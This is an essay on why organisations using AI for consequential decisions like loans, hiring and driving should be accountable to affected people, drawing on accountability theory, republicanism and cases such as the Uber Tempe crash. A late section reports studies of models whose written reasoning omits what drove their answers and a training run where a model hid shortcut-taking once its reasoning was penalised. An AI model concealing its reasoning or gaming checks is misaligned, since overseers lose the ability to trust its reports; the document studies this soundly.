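# Why AI that makes consequential decisions should be accountable to the people it affects

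## What it means to be accountable

Accountability is a relationship in which someone who holds power has to explain how they used it, answer questions about it, and face consequences if the answers are not good enough. People have demanded it of kings, ministers and officials for centuries. They now also demand it of the organisations behind artificial intelligence (AI), because banks, employers and public bodies use AI systems to make decisions and take physical actions that change other people's lives. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) gives the examples of an AI system that decides who gets a bank loan, one that steers an automated vehicle, and one that schedules first responders for shifts. The people affected may have no way to find out why the system acted as it did, challenge it, or make anyone put it right.

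An *affected person* is anyone whose interests the system's decision or action changes. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system, such as the bank, and the *developer* is the one that built or supplied it, often a different company. A *third party* is someone who neither deploys nor directs the system. Most of the people in Kun's examples are third parties, including the loan applicant, the pedestrian in front of the vehicle and the paramedic on the roster. A decision is *consequential* when it materially changes someone's access to credit, work, housing, services or safety.

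### Actor, forum and three rights

Writers on accountability have used the word very loosely. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of charities and other non-governmental organisations, which found 113 different conceptions of accountability. Work on AI mostly avoids this problem by borrowing a definition from public administration. The definition comes from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which is about the European Union, but *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) describes it as widely used for AI too.

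Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor "may face consequences". The actor is a person or organisation, though researchers dispute whether an AI system could ever be an actor. The forum is whoever has the right to demand an account and judge it, such as a court, a regulator, an auditor or sometimes the affected person.

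Under this definition, the forum has three rights. The *information right* is the right to learn what the actor decided or did, how, and why. The *discussion right* is the right to question that account, dispute it, supply facts and get a considered answer. The *sanction right* is the right to impose consequences, or to trigger action by a body that can.

Two details of the definition matter for AI. The actor's obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, but an actor that is free to give any account it likes, to nobody in particular, is not accountable. The forum does not have to be the actor's boss or to have delegated anything to it. Courts have not delegated anything to the companies they judge, nor have loan applicants to the bank. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds a standard for judging the actor's conduct, which Bovens leaves implicit. Without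 one, a forum can ask why a lender refused someone but has no basis for calling the reason bad.

Kun illustrates the three rights with clause 61 of Magna Carta, the charter that King John of England granted his rebellious barons in 1215. In The Magna Carta Project's translation, the barons choose twenty-five from among themselves. If the king or his officials wrong anyone, and four of the twenty-five learn of it, those four go to the king, set out the offence and demand that he correct it. If he does not do so within forty days, the twenty-five may seize his castles, lands and possessions until he has put the matter right to their satisfaction, but they must not harm him or his family. Once the matter is put right, they obey him as before.

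The king is the actor and the twenty-five barons are the forum. The clause spells out the right to sanction in detail, but it gives less support for the other two rights than Kun's reading suggests. The four barons state a grievance and demand redress, and Kun treats the king's duty to explain himself as implied. The wronged person can be "anyone", not only a baron, so the forum and the affected person may be different people. John also promised in this clause never to seek its revocation, but Pope Innocent III annulled the charter within three months.

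### From the request to the update

Kun lays the process out as a Markov chain, a diagram of states joined by arrows, where each arrow stands for a step that happens with some probability. With a bank loan it would run like this:

1. *Delegation.* The bank hands the decision to the AI system. Kun folds the design, deployment and maintenance of the system into this state.
2. *Request.* The forum asks for an explanation and a justification.
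3. *Response.* The bank supplies them.
4. *Debate.* The forum probes the answer and the bank defends it.
5. *Judgment.* The forum evaluates the conduct. If it cannot yet decide, it goes back to the debate or makes a fresh request.
6. *Sanction.* The forum imposes a consequence, which can also be a reward.
7. *Update.* The bank or the developer changes the system.

There are shortcuts. The bank may notice a fault while it is preparing its answer and go straight from the request to the update.

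Real cases tend to skip steps. Kun's example of accountability done well is a 2020 audit by Wilson and colleagues of pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates for other firms. The company tested its models against the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines, under which no group's selection rate may fall below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If a model passes 50 of every 100 men, it has to pass at least 40 of every 100 women. The auditors checked whether pymetrics had implemented the test correctly, whether demographic data had gotten into the training data, and whether tampering or human error could produce an unfair model. The company passed, with qualifications. But the auditors formed their judgment among themselves, going back for more data when they needed it, so the debate step was skipped. The only sanction was publication, and pymetrics had 30 days to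 fix any problems the auditors found before the results were published. The audit team was the forum, and the job candidates play no part in Kun's account.

Kun separates the update from the sanction because he regards the update as the purpose of accountability. People need protection from harmful and inscrutable actions by AI, and punishing a bank for last year's refusals protects nobody from next year's unless the bank changes something. Rewards and punishments are therefore tools for steering future behaviour. Bovens similarly argues that although accountability concerns past conduct, actors who expect a bad judgement adjust in advance.

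I would expect a refused borrower to be less satisfied with this than Kun is.

An update helps future applicants but may do nothing for those already affected. Cranefield and Oren list four kinds of remedy: redress that corrects the original error, sanctions on those responsible, compensation, and a guarantee that the failure will not recur. Kun's update is the last kind, and an organisation can make it without providing the others. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system or the organisation behind it. In one, the chatbot company Character.AI restricted minors' access to its chats before any of the individual lawsuits over harm to teenagers had ended.

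### Five neighbouring ideas

Organisations often offer something similar in place of accountability, but each of these substitutes can exist without accountability.

People can be responsible for a decision without being accountable to the person it affects. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes a personnel officer in a public body who ranks candidates with rating software. Her managers push her to use it, train her badly and leave her no time to do anything else, so they bear much of the responsibility for a bad ranking. Yet an employee who misses a promotion can at most demand an explanation from the personnel department, and the managers owe him nothing. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi point out in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* that the law also sometimes holds people to account when they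 are not morally at fault, as under strict liability.

**Explainability** is the degree to which people can understand why a system produced its output. Suppose the same officer truthfully tells the employee that she relied on the score because it looked like the fairest and most accurate method she had time for. She does not know that the software is unreliable for this kind of post, or why it ranks people as it does. Her explanation is sincere, but Loi and Spielkamp conclude that no reasonable person should accept it and that accountability has failed.

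A bank that publishes its scoring model's error rates is transparent, but nobody has to answer an applicant who finds them alarming. Bovens separates transparency from accountability because transparency does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum. *Accountability Capture* (2025) treats record-keeping in much the same way, because records support accountability when they help someone give an account to a forum. Publicity can still put some pressure on people to explain themselves. Bovens notes that when Dutch and British inspectors put school reports online, there was little evidence that many parents acted on them, but head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves.

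Legal liability determines who must bear a legal cost, but an organisation can pay without answering questions about its conduct. Arkansas used an algorithm to allocate hours of home care under Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and nearly half of the recipients had substantial cuts. Pi and colleagues report that the state granted back pay while resisting an audit of the algorithm. It abandoned the system only after lawsuits and a public outcry.

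**Human oversight.** *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that human supervision easily becomes a formality, and argues that supervisors need the authority to reject or modify what the system recommends. But even supervisors with that authority usually work for the organization that deploys the system. When the insurer UnitedHealth faced a class action over an algorithm that allegedly led it to wrongly deny medical cover, the company stressed that the tool only advised human decision-makers. It also tried to limit how much the plaintiffs could learn about the algorithm, so patients had to fight for an explanation even though, by the company's account, people made the decisions.

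### How much sanction is enough

Kun writes, "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Understanding a powerful system's actions does not by itself correct the imbalance of power. The threat of a sanction gets the actor to take part, accept the judgment and make changes.

*Mapping accountability* (Lindberg, 2013) requires much less. The forum must be able to punish an actor for failing to inform it or to justify a decision. Some forums can also punish the decision itself, but accountability does not require this. Lindberg's example is the ombudsman, an official who investigates public bodies. Ombudsmen typically cannot penalise an agency for its decisions, but they can go to court if it withholds information or refuses to justify itself.

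Bovens argues that accountability requires only the possibility of "consequences", not formal sanctions, because many ombudsmen win redress for people without any formal power to sanction. Consequences can include fines, a veto or damaging publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them, as when a parliament acts on an auditor's report. Lindberg sharply criticizes this definition, arguing that it reinvents an existing concept and misreads "sanction" as meaning only punishment.

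The disagreement matters when the law fines a bank for not giving refused applicants its reasons, but imposes no penalty if those reasons are bad. A bank that gives bad reasons is accountable by Lindberg's test, but not by Bovens's unless a regulator or the press could impose some consequence on it. Kun's view is closer to Bovens's than the slogan suggests, because Kun accepted mere publication as the sanction on pymetrics.

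Lindberg's minimum gives the applicant too little protection, because it penalizes a lender that stays silent but not one that is open about treating her unfairly. Bovens's version serves her better, as long as "consequences" is not defined too broadly. Loi and Spielkamp define it broadly enough to include moral blame and customers taking their business elsewhere. Kun has a good reply to the idea that customer choice is enough, comparing it to the king telling the barons to leave England if they think he plunders too much. A refused applicant has even less leverage than a customer, since the bank has already turned her business away.

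### Which forums an affected person can reach

Bovens distinguishes at least five kinds of forum, and *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) applies the list to automated decisions. The forums differ considerably in how an ordinary person can gain access to them.

| Kind of forum | Who sits in it | An affected person's way in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political | Voters, elected representatives, the media | A vote or a campaign, alongside many others |
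| Legal | Courts | A lawsuit, given money, evidence and a court with jurisdiction |
| Administrative | Regulators, auditors, ombudsmen | A complaint, which the office may or may not pursue |
| Professional | Peers and disciplinary tribunals | A complaint, if a member of a regulated profession was involved |
| Social | Interest groups, customers, the wider public | Open to anyone, but often without power to sanction |

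Kun also counts a manager who reviews the work of AI developers as a forum. No loan applicant gets into that meeting.

In practice, individuals mainly seek accountability through complaints and lawsuits. Pi and colleagues found that people with a tangible, identifiable loss usually start the challenge themselves. A passenger misled by Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares won compensation this way. When the harm is spread thinly over many people or is hard to trace, public-interest groups tend to act for them. Reaching a forum with legal authority may still not be enough. Several European data protection authorities have fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which has largely avoided paying by arguing that it lies outside their jurisdiction. These cases probably make accountability look more effective than it is, because Pi and colleagues drew them from public sources,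 which mostly miss people who never learned that an AI system had judged them or who gave up after one unanswered letter.

Neither definition guarantees that the people affected by a decision can hold the decision-maker to account. Lindberg says they need not be the ones who can, and his sequence begins with a principal handing over power, which a loan applicant never did. He allows for self-appointed principals, such as campaign groups and the press, but they have weak control and must first convince the actor and the society around it that they are entitled to ask for an account. Bovens's definition allows the applicant herself to be a forum, but whether she should be one is a moral question.

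## Why people affected by a decision are owed an account

The case for letting a refused loan applicant demand an account from the bank runs in four steps:

1. AI systems do things that set back the interests of people who do not control them.
2. Those people cannot protect themselves by leaving, by inspecting the system or by bargaining.
3. Anyone who holds that kind of power over others owes them an account of how they use it.
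4. An account protects people only if it comes with all three rights: to information, to discussion and to sanction.

Kun argues for something close to the first two steps and then offers accountability as one answer to the need for protection. But a bank could agree that applicants need protection and still deny that it has to provide any, because people can need something from a business without being owed it. The third step has to connect the need to a duty to meet it, and philosophers disagree about how.

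### Users and everyone else

The first step is the easiest to accept. In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to identify weak teachers, and used its scores in deciding whom to fire. Vredenburgh recounts in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Some of them may have taught badly, just as some refused borrowers would have defaulted. The first step is only that these people lost something, and without an account they cannot tell whether they also have a grievance.

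Kun is inconsistent about who needs protecting. He writes that the people *affected* by AI lack protection, but then sets the goal of a system that protects *users* and puts their interests first. *Digital Domination* (2025) also describes the people under AI's unaccountable power as users. When someone asks a chatbot which coffee machine to buy, one of Kun's examples, the user and the affected person are the same. In lending, the user is the bank and the affected person is the applicant. A credit model that put the bank's interests first would minimise the bank's losses, perhaps by turning away anyone with a slightly unusual file. Similarly, a robotaxi passenger who is late for a train wants the car to hurry, which is against the interests of a pedestrian at the crossing.

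Protecting affected people requires different mechanisms from protecting users. A user can stop using the product, usually has a contract with the supplier, and can ask questions on a screen. Kun wants better interfaces for discussions between AI systems and their users, though he mentions other stakeholders too. The pedestrian has no screen and may not know which company ran the car. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party alongside Bovens's actor and forum, and examines how hard it is for the public to obtain documents about a system and to show a court that they have standing, the right to bring a case.

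The moral case for an account is also stronger when people did not choose the AI that affects them. A user has at least chosen the product, while a pedestrian has chosen nothing and a loan applicant has chosen to apply but not which model will be used to assess her.

### Leaving, inspecting and bargaining

Vredenburgh limits her argument to institutions that are hierarchical and "non-voluntary". She calls an institution non-voluntary if people cannot avoid its coercive or manipulative power, or if it distributes goods that people cannot realistically do without. By this definition, banks can be non-voluntary even for someone who can choose between them.

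Jobs are similar. In Mounk's interview *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, the philosopher explains why the freedom to quit protects workers so poorly. Losing a job means searching for another with a bad mark on your record, so an employer who can fire at will can push people around without much fear that they will leave.

Inspecting the algorithm is also difficult. Trade secrecy law often protects its details, and Vredenburgh notes that many systems are so complex that even the decision-makers cannot explain the outputs. A refused applicant who obtained the code would probably learn very little from it.

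Bargaining works for some people. Pettit puts great weight on unions because workers who act together can stand up to a much more powerful employer. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), in its 2025 revision, describes warehouse and delivery workers whose "bosses" are algorithms that assign workloads, cut paid hours and even dismiss people, typically with no way to contest the result. Those workers at least know one another, whereas applicants refused by a bank are strangers scattered across a country, and none has anything the bank needs.

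Some people reply that markets already provide this accountability. Kun discusses Hoffman and Beato (2025), who favour "permissionless innovation", in which developers release AI products without asking anyone first, then adapt to how customers react. They draw on Grossman (2015), who observed that ride-sharing companies can let almost anyone drive because passengers rate the drivers, and a driver with a dirty car soon stops getting fares. Grossman conceded that the stakes are higher in transport, finance and health care, but still wanted to try the approach there. Hoffman and Beato apply it to AI that might help reduce the threat of nuclear war or pandemics. Kun answers that customer feedback is far too weak for stakes this high and too slow given how fast powerful AI could do harm. He adds that more information does not reliably lead people to the truth, citing social media as proof.

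Customer ratings leave out third parties, such as a cyclist whom a driver nearly hits while carrying a passenger. Kun's example of a market that works is networking equipment, whose makers submit to compatibility tests because nobody will buy a WiFi hotspot that works with only some devices. The person who buys a faulty hotspot is the one who suffers from the fault. Unsafe cars also endanger other people, and for cars Kun cites a legal requirement to have them inspected.

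The market argument does better in lending than this suggests. A rival bank can make money by lending to good borrowers whom the first bank wrongly refused, so an applicant with several lenders to try has some protection. How much protection she has depends on whether those lenders judge her differently. If they all buy the same score, the second lender will repeat the first one's mistake. Vredenburgh similarly argues that if a government required banks to use multiple scoring models, applicants would have less need of a personalised explanation of any one model. So the second step holds better in some markets than in others, and the case for an account is weaker where people have real alternatives.

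### What the duty rests on

Pettit's answer to the third step comes from the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the modern party. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that people are dominated in a choice when another agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will, even if the agent never uses that power. Interfering includes removing an option, penalizing it, or deceiving the person about it.

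The thought experiment behind this involves an enslaved man whose master is so gentle and gullible that the man does nearly everything he likes. The Romans considered such a man unfree because he acts only with his master's permission. Pettit told Mounk that American colonists made the same complaint in the 1760s, when the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act but declared that it kept the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished.

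Suppose that a company schedules its workers with an accurate system, and that decent managers run it. On Pettit's view of freedom, the workers already have a complaint if the managers could change the system tomorrow for any reason and nobody could call them to account. If freedom only meant that nobody interferes with you, they would have no complaint until something went wrong. The duty to answer applies before any harm occurs, which also matters for vehicles that are safer than human drivers.

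One obvious worry is that this makes domination ubiquitous, since, as the philosopher Niko Kolodny points out, any group of strangers could in principle get together and interfere with you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of "cheap domination": if domination is an unavoidable part of social life, it makes no sense to complain about it. Pettit replies that an agent that has power over you now is different from the mere possibility that one might form. He also requires that the agent know about its power. Hostile racists in a café dominate a newcomer only once each of them knows that the others would back him up in telling the newcomer to leave. An employer or a bank clearly meets both conditions.

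I think a refused loan fits this theory less well than a dismissal or a collision, because the bank takes away nothing the applicant already had.

Maas suggests a possible reply in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, that the basic liberties people need to function as equals increasingly depend on AI systems. Pettit's examples of such liberties include access to material resources. Another difficulty is that Pettit compares protective laws to antibodies, which make people immune whether or not they know about them. A regulator that kept the bank firmly in check but told applicants nothing might largely satisfy him. His theory strongly supports limits on the bank's power, but gives weaker support to a letter of reasons.

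**Public reason** supports the letter more directly. Political philosophers in the tradition of John Rawls hold that rules which bind everyone need a justification that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or view of the good life. A lender that refused people on an astrologer's advice could honestly state its reason, but applicants who do not believe in astrology would have no cause to accept it. This approach gives the forum a standard for judging the account, but philosophers developed it mainly for the state and dispute how far it binds a private lender. Vredenburgh asks only that decision-makers give the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, which need not be reasons that every citizen should find sufficient.

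Vredenburgh's argument starts from Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the police arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge, and the authorities eventually execute him. He cannot influence the rules, plan his life around them or correct a mistake in how officials apply them. Vredenburgh calls the ability to do these things "informed self-advocacy". These abilities depend on one another, since it would be irrational to spend years qualifying for a mortgage if a clerical error could ruin the plan and you had no way to fix it. To count as a right, a protection for these abilities has to guard an important interest against a real threat, and do so better than the alternatives and without imposing too great a burden.

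One alternative is to give people evidence of unfairness without an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for a number of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a discrimination complaint. That small piece of evidence was enough for him, but Vredenburgh asks us to imagine applicants like Kyle whose fathers are not lawyers. Most would not know what the test was supposed to measure or how well it did so. They would need the employer's reasons for thinking the test appropriate.

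On cost, she argues that people usually need a general description of the rules and free experts to help them use it. Her example is an Australian system for detecting overpaid welfare benefits, which assumed that people earned their annual income evenly across the year. If someone earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six, the system would treat them as earning 1,000 dollars every fortnight, even when they had no work. Once campaigns publicised the method, people could correct false debt notices without a detailed explanation of their own case.

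*No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) rejects most versions of this right, including a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained and a right grounded in public reason. According to the MINT research group's summary (2025), the paper accepts that explanations are sometimes important but finds a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. These objections count more against a right to have everything explained than against Vredenburgh, who already exempts low-stakes decisions and leaves open whether most hiring decisions require explanations. Her argument is more seriously limited by its focus on institutions with rules. It helps the applicant a great deal, but it does less for a pedestrian who has half a second to react and isn't planning around rules.

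The remaining reason to give people an account is to prevent future harm. Kun wants accountability to improve future systems, and he cites a study by Neyland (2016) of a video surveillance project that answered to an ethics board. The board's questions went back to the developers between meetings, and some carried over into later projects. This reason applies to pedestrians as well as borrowers, but it does not explain why the bank owes anything to an individual applicant. If random expert audits prevented more wrong refusals per pound than answering applicants' letters did, a bank that cared only about prevention would stop answering the letters.

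Vredenburgh gives the best argument that the refused borrower is owed an account. Pettit's argument is better for the worker and the pedestrian, because someone else has power over them and could use it against them at will.

### If everything affects everyone

Extending the duty from users to everyone affected by a decision risks making it too broad. Refusing a loan affects the applicant, her children, the builder she would have hired and the bank's shareholders. It is hard to see how the bank could owe all of them an account.

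In debates about voting, political theorists have long argued over the all-affected principle, which gives people a say in decisions that affect their interests. Fung and Gray, introducing a volume on the principle, write that because democracies are organised by territory, some people have no democratic way to influence decisions that profoundly affect their interests. However, Goodin argues in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) that we cannot identify the voters by looking at whom a decision actually affects, because that depends on what the voters decide. We would have to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which means nearly everyone in the world.

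Goodin keeps the principle despite this. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he says that in an ideal world everyone would get a vote, though there should still be limits on what they can vote on. A bank would find it harder to accept having to answer to the whole world.

But accounts differ from votes, because each extra voter dilutes everyone else's influence, while a bank can publish its error rates to a million people as easily as to one. People can also be owed different things. Angell and Huseby discuss a rule that would weight a person's vote by how much the decision affects her compared with other people. Matching what people get to how much they are affected works better for accountability than for elections, because accountability already has separate parts. The builder can read the published figures, while the applicant gets the reasons for the decision, a chance to dispute them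 and a way to take her case to a regulator.

The second and third steps narrow the group further, because they concern power as well as effects. The bank has no particular power over the builder, who can look for other customers. Pettit excludes trivial interference, and asks whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Some cases are still hard to settle, such as a husband whose home depends on his wife's loan application. Lawmakers will have to draw a somewhat arbitrary line, as they do when they decide who can sue over a negligent accident.

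### A refused loan with one right missing

To test the fourth step, suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan only because her credit file contains a default that belongs to someone else with the same name.

Without the right to information, she can still write to the bank, and a regulator can still fine it, but she knows only that the bank turned her down. She guesses that it was worried about her income and sends her payslips. But the bank turned her down because of the default on her file, not her income, so the default stays there.

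If the bank instead tells her about the default but accepts no replies, she has information but no chance for discussion. The regulator checks whether the bank applied its rules correctly to the file it held, and finds that it did. The bank passes the inspection because the only person who knows the file is wrong can't tell anyone.

Without the sanction right, she can learn about the default and send proof that it is not hers, but the bank can still refuse her. Many banks would correct the mistake anyway, because they want good customers. But if checking her documents costs more than the loan would earn, the bank saves money by refusing her again.

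The test supports a slightly weaker claim than the fourth step. Information alone would help this woman somewhat, because she could take her proof to another lender, and Kyle Behm's father filed a complaint without any explanation from the employers. So an account that lacks one of the three rights can still protect people to some extent, but it leaves mistakes that the other two rights cannot reliably fix. Vredenburgh similarly argues that people cannot use an explanation to overturn a decision if there is no appeals process, and that an appeals process is useless to people who do not know whether they have grounds to appeal.

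A mistaken file is easier to contest than a bad rule. Suppose the file is correct, but the bank marks down anyone who has moved house twice in a year. The applicant's own documents no longer help, because she would have to argue that moving house is a poor guide to who repays, and for that she needs data about other borrowers. *Beyond transparency* similarly criticises two popular remedies, transparency and counterfactual explanations, for leaving people dependent on AI experts and officials. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have had to be different for the decision to go her way. It therefore makes sense for someone else to exercise some of the applicant's rights on her behalf. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) includes lawyers and advocacy groups among the possible forums for this reason.

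### Human deciders are opaque too

A loan officer may not know why she turned someone down. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics of opaque AI hold it to a standard that people could never meet. Humans often act on hunches and invent the reasons afterwards. Even judges, who have to give written reasons, are about as susceptible to prejudicial publicity as jurors. If we accept ordinary reasons from people, we should accept the same sort of reasons from machines, such as which factors counted and how heavily. The standard should rise with the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides.

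Hill replies in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that human opacity is at least familiar. Human minds evolved slowly and resemble one another, so people go wrong in predictable ways. AI systems change fast, differ widely and may discover new forms of discrimination and new ways to hide them. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

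Hill's argument is plausible, but one part of his support is weak. He cites mathematical results showing that an algorithm cannot satisfy several definitions of fairness at once. Zerilli and colleagues had already noted that those limits also apply to human decision-makers.

The double-standard argument weakens the case for accountability less than it first appears to. Zerilli and colleagues support some kind of right to an explanation. They object to demands for a system's inner workings, but the refused applicant only wanted to know which default the bank had found and to have someone look at her proof. She could ask the same of a human loan officer, and Vredenburgh's argument applies to human bureaucracies as much as to algorithms.

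Zerilli and colleagues also say that machines do not need the threat of punishment, because nothing can tempt them to behave badly. Even if that is true of machines, the bank that chose the model and profits from it can be tempted.

In 1978, Langer and colleagues found that people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if the person gave a reason, even when the reason was only that they had to make copies. This is a good argument for a right to discuss decisions, because people who are so easily satisfied by a reason need a chance to ask further questions.

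## Who answers when an AI system acts

An applicant refused by an AI system needs someone to answer her questions. That could be the system itself, the person supervising it, the deployer or the developer, but each of the last three can say another is responsible. Air Canada argued before a tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a passenger. The software company Workday is arguing in court that employers, not its ranking tools, turned job applicants down. After an experimental Uber car killed a pedestrian, prosecutors charged the woman in the driver's seat but not the company.

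In these disputes, someone may be evading responsibility. Some philosophers have the more radical worry that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and had enough control to prevent the harm. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets that condition. If a lift falls, either the manufacturer built it badly or the owner failed to maintain it. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory behaves in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict. Nobody then meets the condition, even when the machine does something we would normally hold a person responsible for. Matthias thought society could avoid this responsibility gap only by giving up such machines, which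 he considered unrealistic.

One of the usual legal reasons for holding companies to what their computers do is that a computer does only what its programmers direct. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary by the Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman, cites a 1972 American case in which judges used this reasoning to hold an insurer to a policy renewal made by its computer. That was a fair description of an insurer's computer in 1972, but it poorly describes a model that ranks job applicants using patterns it found in data, which no programmer wrote down.

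One reply to Matthias is that people can owe an answer without being to blame. Cranefield and Oren draw on work in public administration that separates answerability, the expectation that someone will give an account when asked, from blameworthiness and legal liability. A restaurant that served bad oysters from a normally reliable supplier may have done nothing wrong. The customer who fell ill can still expect it to tell her where the oysters came from, take them off the menu and refund her meal. Similarly, a bank that could not have foreseen why its model would refuse someone may not deserve punishment, but it can still look into the case because it has the file, the model and the power to reverse the refusal.

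Another reply is that a company is responsible for choosing to use an unpredictable system. It cannot foresee which applicants the system will wrongly reject, but it can foresee that there will be some. It also decides how much to test the system, what records to keep and whether anyone can appeal.

This second reply works best against careless companies. Suppose that a hospital thoroughly tests a diagnostic system and adopts it because it makes fewer mistakes than the doctors, and a patient then dies of an error that nobody could have anticipated. Adopting the system was a good decision, so it would be odd to blame anyone for it, and part of Matthias's gap remains. The patient's family can still get an explanation, compensation and a change to the system, even though there is no culprit. Families whose relatives die from unforeseeable reactions to a drug are in the same position, and people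 still expect the drug company to answer to them.

### Could the system answer for itself?

Cranefield and Oren want to build software agents that can take part in accountability themselves, by keeping records in case someone asks, answering questions and changing how they work. They illustrate this with a fictional earthquake. A supply robot gives way to a rescue robot on a narrow route, makes a detour and runs into debris that isn't on its map. The supplies arrive hours late, and the wounded get worse.

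The human operator asks the supply robot why it took the detour and asks the rescue robot why it was in the way. The operator then asks why the supply robot didn't request a special mapping flight. It replies that its rules allow this only if the mission has high priority and the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and sends a drone with the supplies. The operator also tells the mapping drones to fly more often and postpone their maintenance checks, and a few days later several of the drones stop working. A supervisor investigates, using the same procedure that exposed the bad rule in the robots, and finds that the operator made a mistake by not consulting a maintenance technician.

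Real cases will be harder than this one. Only the operator and the supervisor can question the robot, so the wounded never get to ask it anything. The robot's answer is also reliable because it follows a written numerical rule and can report that rule, which is not true of most modern AI. A language model has no such rule to look up. It generates an explanation much as it generates any other text, and the explanation can leave out what actually drove the result.

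Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer by adding a hint about the answer to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

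Those models are now old, but Google described a related problem in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have overestimated how much the model's behaviour had improved. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

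A model's stated reasons can still help an investigator decide where to look, as long as somebody else keeps the records to check them against.

Google's accident also shows how hard it is to sanction a machine. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into the goals it is accountable for, to avoid sanctions. This assumes that the agent has goals a sanction would set back, and its developer decides whether it does. A fine has no effect on a system that has no money, and such a system cannot compensate anyone. Its developer can penalise it in training or switch it off, which may protect people in future, but the penalty may also teach it to hide the behaviour. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on AI agents whose decisions we cannot interpret and which act at enormous speed and scale.

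Legislators could make an AI system a legal person, as companies are, and require a fund to pay claims against it. Lawyers have discussed legal personality for AI since at least 1992. But a company could set up a small fund for a risky system and shield the rest of its money from claims. A person injured by the system could then be worse off than if she had sued the company. For now, a system's ability to explain itself well mainly helps the people who are accountable for it.

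### The person in the seat

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed her looking down just before the impact. Within days the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against Vasquez, as Elish recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019).

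The car had also failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported two months later that the software had not recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car was a modified Volvo whose own automatic braking did not work while Uber's software was driving.

In its 2019 final report, the NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It added that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also cut its test-car crews from two people to one.

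Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

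Aviation regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under that rule, if the plane then crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and two junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The nose got so high that the computer rejected its own readings and stopped warning of a stall, so whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake, the warning came back on. All 228 people on board died. American headlines focused on the pilots, though Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other planes.

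Vasquez fits the concept less neatly than the pilots do. Her only job was to supervise the car, and the investigators found that she was looking at her phone. Elish wrote before the final report and the indictment, and about how the public assigns blame, not what the law says. Still, Uber decided how many people sat in the car, how closely to check that they were watching and whether the Volvo's automatic braking would work. Vasquez, the only person prosecuted, decided none of these things. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family on undisclosed terms, so they got some form of redress but no public hearing of the company's conduct.

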